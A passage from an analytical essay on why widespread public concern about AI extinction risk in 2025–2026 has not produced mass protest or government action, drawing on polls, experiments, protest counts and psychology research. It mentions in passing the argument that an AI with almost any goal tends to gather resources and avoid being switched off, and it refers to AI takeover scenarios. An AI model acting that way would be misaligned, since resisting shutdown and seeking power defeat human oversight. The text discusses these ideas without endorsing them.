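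Bryson Gillette also tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. High scorers worried more, and 79% of them called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But 77% of high scorers also expected superhuman AI to arrive, compared with 54% of low scorers. Age, education and income may account for part of both gaps. If knowledge itself causes the gaps, teaching people about AI would make them more worried and more convinced that nobody will stop it.

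Some people who say that nothing can stop AI may have first decided that they did not want to give up their free time to try. Behaviour is harder to dismiss as a rationalisation than stated beliefs are. The most senior employees of the AI companies signed the July letter at a higher rate than their colleagues, as one would expect if people act more readily when they have more influence. But senior staff may also know more about the danger and have less reason to fear for their jobs.

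## Disbelief and missing information

The people who raise the alarm might also know things that everyone else doesn't. A mother who would give up every Saturday to protect her children from a superintelligence will stay at home if she thinks nobody can build one, even if she is altruistic, thinks decades ahead and believes that protest works.

Some people have not heard that AI researchers discuss human extinction. Others have heard but think AI powerful enough to cause it is impossible or far off. Some think the warnings are marketing, and some are waiting for experts to settle their disagreements. Campaigners need to know which group is largest, because publicity helps most with people who have not heard the warnings. People who suspect marketing may grow more suspicious each time an AI company's chief executive gives a warning.

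### Whether people have heard the warnings

Even in 2021, Gooen did not think ignorance could explain governments' silence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller in 2014, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had spoken publicly about the subject.

Voters had less reason than officials to come across the argument. Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article suggests that the public became aware of the fears only in the summer of 2026. For most of the previous two years, people had paid more attention to what AI might do to the economy. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and in September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. A colleague who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams responded that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was more than 10%.

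Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains why such a figure shocked outsiders. People inside an AI company can use 10% to mean that they are very uncertain about a new technology, but to anyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

People may have heard the number without hearing the argument behind it. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, said he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Many specialists haven't heard the arguments either. Only 21% of the AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that a system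 with almost any goal will tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, which may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read more. But 78% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many experts held that view without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

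Most voters accept warnings about extinction from AI when asked about them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ignorance of the risk could explain why these voters had done nothing by then. It is a weaker explanation for the autumn of 2026, when the warnings were in the news but few voters treated AI as a top issue, although two months is not long for a movement to form.

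### The case that superintelligence is impossible or far off

When Gooen's post reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most people who replied called AGI a pipe dream. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a student who also worked in data science wrote that he had never met anyone outside that movement who seriously believed superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades. He thought investors seemed to doubt it too, since they had valued the AI company DeepMind at only $400 million in 2014. A week later he added Anthropic as a counterexample. It had raised $124 million with few staff and no product, and he could only see this as a bet on incredible progress.

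Haydn Belfield, who worked on AI policy, expected governments to pay attention once transformative AI was no longer several decades away, as they had with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, cited an estimate of more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He argued that if people heard aliens had a 10% chance of landing within 15 years, they should start preparing immediately. David Manheim replied that governments with reliable evidence of aliens arriving in ten years would fight about it and commission studies.

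Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gives the sceptics' case in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a late-2025 essay. He imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour discussing the best fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expects to clone one. Newport thinks people who warn about superintelligence skip the same question. After ChatGPT, he says, they went from treating a dangerous AI as hypothetical to expecting it, without explaining how anyone would build it. If pressed, they say an AI slightly smarter than people will build a smarter one, and so on. Newport calls this a sleight of hand, because nobody knows how to build the first AI in the series.

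A safety researcher who commented on the essay agreed that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would not lead to superintelligence. But he pointed out that many experts who share this doubt still think another method might succeed within 20 years. He compared the situation to tens of thousands of experts spending billions on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*. Even if the sceptics among them expected it to take 15 years instead of five, he thought people should certainly be discussing how to fence it in.

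*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that AI is a normal technology, as electricity and the internet are, though an important one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then change how they work to use them. The last step usually takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give society time to adapt. They also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings greater power, because people can limit what a system can do. They want governments to prepare for many kinds of accident and misuse, and they oppose restricting AI to a few developers because that would concentrate power.

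If these writers are right, the public has judged the danger of extinction correctly, and its calm needs no other explanation. But people who dismiss superintelligence can still have a reason to demand that the companies slow down. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Newport calls OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack negligent. He compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest. He thinks companies that believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way, and he wants outside intervention.

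Some of the sceptics' claims about what AI can do quickly became outdated. In 2025 Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce programs more advanced than basic demonstrations. By September 2026 he described AI agents as a common tool that millions of software developers used daily with few problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, though this is Anthropic's own count and people still direct the work.

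One of Newport's readers pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%. The Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in September under standard conditions, and 99.9% with extra features OpenAI designed to help it manage information. Another reader replied that such tests measure knowledge of a well-defined task more than intelligence.

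Nobody has refuted Newport's central claim that we do not know how to build a superintelligence. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in 2025, 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But people who feel safe because AI cannot yet do a particular task will probably have to revise that view often.

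### The suspicion of marketing

The idea that AI companies profit from frightening people predates the events of 2026. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments were science fiction and helped the companies recruit certain kinds of people.

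After Amodei and Altman called for a slower race, several columnists repeated the charge that such warnings distract from AI's real problems. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complains that people who argue over apocalypse or redemption ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

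A listener who suspects marketing learns little from a warning. Suppose that she puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and thinks the companies would be 90% likely to warn the public if the danger were real. If she also thinks they would be 60% likely to give the same warning without any danger, in order to attract investors, then hearing it should raise her estimate to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 14%.

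If she thought there was only a 10% chance they would give a warning when there was no danger, the same words should raise her estimate to 50%. Two sensible people can therefore react very differently to the same speech.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the marketing explanation. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, which summarises an analysis in *MIT Technology Review*, points out that telling people your product might cause a catastrophe is not an obvious way to sell it. Scientists and philosophers gave similar warnings before most of these companies existed, and Coxon gave up his job. Newport considers the companies' ideas absurd, but the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he believes that these ideas drive their most irresponsible behaviour. A sincere warning can also be profitable, however. Gooen noticed in 2021 that OpenAI seemed to regard talk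 of AGI as good marketing, first for attracting staff and later for raising money.

Suspicion can also silence people in government. Someone replying to Gooen said that many people in AI policy regarded the debate about extinction as a huge distraction, so an official who raised the subject risked appearing to work against the public interest. Several years later, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* still said policymakers were inclined to dismiss the concerns as overblown and speculative.

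### Waiting for the experts to agree

Other people have no firm opinion about the warnings and see that experts have not settled the question. Axios quotes a complaint that people who put a number on the chance of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, but there are no known cases of a civilisation building superintelligence from which to estimate the chance of doom.

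Disagreement should reduce a listener's fear, but it seldom justifies ignoring the danger. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that they are wrong and the risk is 20%. Her overall estimate is then 0.1 × 20% = 2%, far more than people accept from bridges or aircraft.

Waiting can still be reasonable if better evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. A commenter replying to Gooen suggested that governments think this way, assuming that in an emergency they could shut down a company or its computers by force, as they had shut down early digital currencies. Another commenter thought that a government would nationalise or close a company six months away from a dangerous AGI. Gooen doubted this because he expected one department to see a 5% chance that AGI was six months away while the departments with the power to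 act did nothing. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about waiting, because they may disagree about whether the danger will be obvious while someone can still stop it.

### What AI researchers say

Surveys of AI researchers seem to support both sides. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

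In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a different question and let people answer in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take the survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the 3,718 who answered this question, only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

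These results are consistent because, as in the election polls, people can take a problem seriously without ranking it first. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but is almost certain that criminals will misuse AI would probably name misuse as her greatest worry.

People answering an open question also mention only what comes to mind, whereas a probability question brings up extinction and requires a number. Some people who have never thought about it may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows?". O’Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a prediction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also point out that the organisers of the 2023 survey have a particular interest in existential risk.

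The 3.4% figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0% about advanced AI, 1.6% about unspecified safety fears and 1.0% about human disempowerment. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since some answers fell into several categories. Extinction and loss of control are still a minority concern on this broader count.

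O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. However, 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and only 24% disagreed, so most cannot have thought it impossible. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). The survey is a limited guide to opinion in late 2026 because only about one in 20 of those invited completed it, more than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and they answered two years before the Hugging Face attack.

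### Experiments that give people information

If people are calm because they lack information, giving it to them should change their views. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned either to a control group that read nothing or to one of three groups that read five news headlines with short introductions. Depending on the group, the news was about AI destroying humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits.

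In the first experiment, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment found a similar increase of 0.25 points, although the effect was less certain on a ten-point scale. Warnings can therefore change beliefs, but five headlines changed them only slightly.

Participants thought existential catastrophes were much less likely than present harms, as the disbelief explanation predicts, but they rated the impact of both as roughly equally significant. Even if they came to believe that extinction was as likely as job losses, they might not treat it as more important.

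Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms, and they found no consistent evidence that they do. In one experiment, headlines with such warnings seemed to lower ratings of the impact of present harms, but the next experiment did not replicate this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, also finds little support for the distraction claim. The experiments studied only individuals, so warnings could still affect which dangers governments and funders attend to, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

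The outcomes listed in Hoes and Gilardi's study include signing a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to political action than giving a rating. The main text reports no result for the petition, so the published findings show a change in opinion but not in behaviour.

Kestin and Soares studied a longer and more persuasive presentation. In March 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The organisers gave the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

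The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went on developing AI largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of people did not change their answer. Those who had known least about the subject moved most:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
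|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a wish to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The 20% fall among experts amounts to two people. The survey ended with the event, so we do not know whether anyone later donated, protested or wrote to a politician.

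Before the event, people who had read a great deal about the danger did not give higher estimates than those who had read little, which the information explanation does not easily explain. Both groups may already have been unusually worried, or reading about AI may matter less than being in a room with someone who is certain of the danger.

### The well informed who go on building

If missing information is the main reason for inaction, people who know more should act more. Coxon fits this prediction, but many of those who know most continue to build AI. The Anthropic safety leader who put the chance of everyone dying within a decade above 10% was still working there when he said so. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Jonathan Liu, who created an AI agent that swipes through a dating app for its user, told Kaste that he hoped for a utopia in which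 nobody had to work. He also said that superhuman AI might kill off humanity.

A defender of the information explanation can reply that people who build AI are not a fair sample of the well informed. Those who find the danger intolerable resign or never apply, which leaves people who think the risk is small, the benefits are large or their own work helps. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. The gap may exist because researchers have learned something reassuring that the public does not know, or because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

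That reply does not cover members of the public who have heard the warnings, believe them and have no job in AI to protect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) observe that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, which they attribute partly to psychological barriers. Someone who has just raised her estimate of the risk from 50% to 70% does not obviously need a better estimate before she acts.

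## Fear, attention and organisation: why worry may not become action

People who believe the warnings may still push them out of their minds, have more urgent things to worry about, or never hear from anyone who wants their help. Trippenbach and three colleagues want a mass movement for AI regulation, and in November 2025 they tried to explain why three years of prominent warnings had not produced one. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies the audiences and messages that might help create such a movement.

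Between August 2021 and September 2025, Google searches worldwide for "AI extinction" were rare. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement on AI risk, and Britain's AI summit that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. People then searched for "AI suicide" in large numbers, and searches about regulation rose too.

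Google Trends measures a search's popularity relative to other searches, and people can want a law without searching for it. The data also end before the events of 2026. But the data are consistent with the polls the four authors cite, in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that barely changed.

### Three psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues blame *mortality avoidance* first. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and existing worldview. Many people avoid talking about death even with relatives who have cancer, and research on advertising suggests that reminders of death make people more resistant to change. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention and then make them dismiss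 it.

The theory is weaker than this account suggests. When Richard Klein and colleagues repeated one of its classic experiments in 21 laboratories, they found little evidence that thinking about death made people defend their worldview, though supporters of the theory dispute their analysis. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made readers slightly more inclined to believe in it. The story that prompted the public to search online was also about a death. People may avoid thinking about their own death but not a stranger's, but Trippenbach and colleagues think the story gripped parents because they could imagine losing their own child.

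*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every six months, it will be 1,024 times as high after five years. Someone who saw the first doubling and assumed the same increase every six months would expect it to be only 11 times as high. Even well-educated people who know about the bias make this mistake, so a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development may feel absurd to them. However, about half of the Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll expected superhuman AI within five years, so they were not underestimating the speed of AI progress by much, if at all.

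The *self-reference effect* is the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know the idea only from films, which may make it seem like fiction. A parent, however, can easily picture a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot all night. This barrier fits the search data best, but the effect concerns memory, and people can remember a warning without acting on it.

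Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to think about death and stay effective, which would make them poor judges of what motivates everyone else.

### Talking about jobs and children instead

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least persuasive. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

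The test ranked six themes, so one had to come last even if all six were persuasive, as in the election polls that ranked issues. The test also cannot separate fear from disbelief, because someone who thinks extinction is impossible will reject a message about it without feeling any dread. Participants also did not have to sign a petition or ring a politician. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about their jobs seldom saw politics as the answer and often felt it was up to them to retrain. The most persuasive theme may therefore not be the one that gets people to act.

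Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless propose that campaigners begin with harms people already recognise. A law prompted by suicides linked to chatbots could require safety tests before release and independent audits, establish legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental cause. They admit that this approach might go no further than age limits for chatbots. Like the laws already passed, such a law would not necessarily slow the race.

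### Denial, and trust that someone is in charge

PauseAI, an international group that has campaigned since 2023 for a pause in frontier development, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that most people believe technology is easy to control, clever people are in charge and their children will grow old. A warning about extinction contradicts all of these beliefs. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort *cognitive dissonance*, and people can relieve it by deciding that the scientists giving the warning are paid by technology companies, want attention or belong to a cult.

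PauseAI also describes *normalcy bias*, the tendency to carry on as usual in a disaster. On 11 September 2001, survivors in the World Trade Center waited six minutes on average before leaving, and about 1,000 people shut down their computers or finished other office tasks first. But that emergency had just begun, whereas the public has had years to think about AI.

It is hard to attribute disagreement to denial, because a person who has studied the arguments and found them weak will also say that the danger is exaggerated. PauseAI itself concedes that people have good reason to be wary, since every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. There is also evidence against the idea that people trust whoever is in charge. In Seismic's survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Most Americans have little confidence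 that their government can regulate AI.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum essay written when Microsoft's Bing chatbot was behaving erratically, puts more weight on social rewards. People gain by holding the same beliefs as those around them, so arguments for those beliefs come to mind more easily. They also develop "ugh fields", subjects so unpleasant that they avoid thinking about them. The essayist, who has done academic research on cognitive biases, thinks this is why many Americans grew more sceptical about climate change as scientists came to agree on it. He hoped that alarming behaviour by AI systems would change minds before opinions on AI hardened in the same way.

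His own experience suggests that avoidance explains the behaviour of AI researchers better than that of the public. He was surprised by how easily he could persuade ordinary people that AI might be an existential danger, and by how hard it was to persuade experts. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about it, as saying that he probably had not wanted to think too much about the danger, because it is hard to accept that decades of your own work might threaten humanity. People who don't work in AI don't have this reason to avoid the subject.

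Most of these ideas come from research on other subjects:

| Mechanism | Where the evidence comes from | Evidence its supporters give about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding thoughts of death | Reminders of death, talks about cancer, advertising | No direct test |
| Underestimating exponential growth | Estimation tasks | No direct test |
| Self-reference | Memory experiments | Indirect: searches and the message test |
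| Normalcy bias | Behaviour in disasters | None |
| Cognitive dissonance | General psychology | Anecdotes, such as Bengio's |
| Motivated reasoning | Opinion on climate change | The essayist's own conversations |

### Competition for attention

People may neglect a danger they recognise because other things worry them more. In a June 2025 Seismic survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. American voters similarly ranked it below the cost of living in 2026.

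People can become worried about more issues without having more time to act on them. Matthew Sisco and colleagues found that people paid less attention to climate change during the Covid-19 pandemic but did not worry about it any less. Suppose a woman has four hours a month for politics and spends them all on the two issues she cares about most. If AI rises from 30th on her list to 10th, she will tell a pollster that she is more concerned, but she will still spend no time on it. AI could therefore rise on people's lists of concerns for years before they mobilise.

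Trippenbach and colleagues say that many people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less secure. Poorer people, who trust institutions less, are also more worried about AI. They may direct their anger about it at whichever politicians they blame for other problems, such as their rent.

People may also have talked less about AI's dangers as they became familiar with the technology. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says the warnings were everywhere in 2023, until people started using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and the subject was back in the news within months.

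### Whether anyone asked

Political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady wrote in 1995 that people stay out of politics because they can't take part, don't want to, or were never asked. Sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald had argued in 1977 that there are always enough aggrieved people to form a movement, but that organisations don't always have the money, staff and contacts to bring them together.

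Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured how many sympathisers in a Dutch town joined a huge demonstration against cruise missiles in 1983. About 75% of residents sympathised with the cause, and about 60% were sympathisers whom the campaign had reached. Only 10% of residents intended to go, and 4% went, which was about one in 15 of the sympathisers the campaign had reached. About 170 million American adults think AI is moving too fast. If campaigners had asked 1% of them to march and the same share had gone, about 115,000 people would have taken part.

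No protest against the AI race has come close to that. Either campaigners have reached very few people, or their appeals are much less persuasive than the Dutch ones, which made a specific demand and had the support of churches, unions and political parties.

There is good evidence that campaigners did not try to reach many people. Transformer reports that the AI safety field preferred for years to talk to researchers, executives and officials. Its members feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, with some reason, since Bostrom's bestseller on the subject helped inspire OpenAI. A survey around 2024 asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, and they mainly complained that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, says that the field's members rarely try anything without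 firm proof that it will work. Seismic found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, but few women work on AI safety.

Some insiders still defend this approach. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the field's greatest assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also fears that a movement broad enough to attract many people would drop extinction from its demands. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing opposition to AI, replies that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up. Yudkowsky and Soares, who spent decades treating mass persuasion as a distraction, have recently begun seeking public support.

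Campaigners also have less money than the industry. Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* reports that Tomorrow Together, one of several groups that favour regulation, spent $6.5 million on the midterms. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes regulation, was expected to spend $200 million, according to Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026).

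### How large the protests have been

London's AI protests grew when experienced organisers arrived. About 20 people joined a PauseAI protest there in May 2024, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024), and a few dozen came in the summer of 2025. In February 2026, a march drew about 300 people at its peak, or 500 over the whole day by one organiser's count. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* calls it the largest AI protest Britain had seen. PauseAI had joined forces with Pull the Plug, a new group that a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion had helped to start. Hundreds marched again that autumn, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

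The largest American march against the race took place in San Francisco on 11 July 2026. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) puts the crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives the lower figure in its title. The organisers, Stop the AI Race, wanted the head of every major developer to promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same. The demand was clear but conditional, and only a handful of executives could meet it.

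By 14 November the group was asking Trump and Xi Jinping for a treaty to ban superintelligence. It held rallies in about 20 cities, with about 150 people in San Francisco and 100 in Paris, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

A better-organised campaign, Irreplaceable, began in August. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions. It plans to build a mass movement and win binding federal rules by 2030, according to its *Our Plan*. It wants ordinary people to have a say in how companies use AI and a stake in the economy, and it wants a slowdown of systems that threaten humanity. More than 20 organisations, including National Nurses United and the Women's March, backed its national walkout on 20 October.

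A hostile Protos article, *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, reports that the Irreplaceable campaign pays organisers $2,000 a week, does not name its donors and has links to the Center for AI Safety. It quotes a sceptic who calls the campaign astroturfing, meaning paid activism presented as spontaneous. Large movements normally pay organisers, but secrecy about donors makes the charge harder to answer.

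People walked out in 50 cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Some of their signs were about water and data centres. In Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, Colorado organisers talk about cheating, programmers' jobs, the climate and a statewide moratorium, and nobody mentions extinction. This is what Leicht feared, although the national campaign's demands still address catastrophic risk.

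Americans were still willing to protest about other issues. Three days before the walkout, an estimated 9 million people attended about 3,000 No Kings events against Trump, according to San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026). The average event drew about 3,000 people, more than seven times the highest estimate for the July march. But No Kings had been growing since June 2025 and had a midterm election to campaign for.

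### Whether these mechanisms explain too much

People have always feared death, misjudged exponential growth and had bills to pay, yet enormous crowds marched against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. These factors alone therefore do not explain why the public has been quiet about AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear war was not abstract in 1983. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This defends the self-reference effect well but undermines the argument from mortality avoidance. A film about nuclear war reminds viewers of their own death at least as forcefully as a talk about superintelligence does, so fear of death cannot explain why people marched against one danger and not the other.

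If people need something concrete, real incidents should bring them onto the streets. San Francisco's largest march, in July, took place just before the news of the attack on Hugging Face. Despite the attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown, only about two dozen people came to a rally on 17 September (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Turnout may have been lower because the rally was on a Thursday morning and the July march was on a Saturday, but the Saturday rally in November was also smaller than July's. An attack on a software company may still be too remote from most people's lives, but anyone who argues this should say in advance what kind of incident would be close enough. Otherwise they can explain any amount of public calm by saying that the last incident was too abstract.

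Blaming a lack of organisers can become circular in the same way, since every large movement has had some. The campaign against data centres provides a partial test of this explanation. Common Dreams' *Funders Need to Catch Up to the Anti-Data Center Movement* (2026) counts 833 active local groups in 49 states, and reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. According to the article, which a funder of climate activism wrote to encourage others to give, the groups did this with almost no money from foundations. Their members met in church basements and at planning hearings, where a county board was about to vote on a particular building. Irreplaceable had paid staff and national partners within two months of its launch, but its supporters had no similar vote to influence on whether OpenAI should train its next model.

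## Why governments move slowly when voters are worried

Officials who take the danger seriously may still be unable to act on it. In a reply to Gooen's 2021 post, David Manheim wrote that Gooen was treating government as one person who notices a threat and responds. Government agencies have separate legal powers. The Defense Department is not allowed to interfere with business at home, and the FBI can enforce only existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices business practices, could write rules, and Manheim said it was already drafting some for particular uses of AI. He saw some merit in these limits, because a state whose agencies can impose new rules on any company they choose is closer to a dictatorship.

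Five years later, people were still asking Congress to fill the gap. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of business leaders called for the government to have authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. The same month, more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives formed a caucus that will investigate AI incidents by calling their contacts in industry and the intelligence services, though it cannot force companies to answer.

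Governments can be slow even when they have the legal authority to act. The Commerce Department can act against companies that smuggle AI chips, and its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of chips from Nvidia. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, the agents continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist about a year later, after the company had become a national scandal. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the order of events alone does not prove that the lawyers caused the delay.

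Another person who replied to Gooen blamed elections. He cited an interview with Barack Obama as evidence that reasonable officials understand the case for worrying about AI. But he said they have to make allies and win the next election before they can act, and voters look even less far ahead than officials do. But short election cycles can also make politicians move quickly. An adviser to Democratic candidates told Mills that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the 2026 election approached. Voters could see the data centres, so the governors had much more reason to respond before November than they have to act on a catastrophe that might happen after they leave office.

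Manheim also thought that governments struggle with anything more than a few years away, and act on it only if it is practically certain. In 2025 a budget bill before the Senate would have frozen state AI laws for ten years. OpenAI did not exist ten years before that, so nobody in 2025 could have known which rules the states would need by 2035. The Senate removed the freeze, but a House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

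Governments are slow to act on dangers that seem far off, but that explains less in 2026 than it did in 2021, because the AI companies now expect the danger within a few years. Governments' demand for certainty before they act may matter more, since experts still disagree about whether there is a danger.

### The money in the 2026 elections

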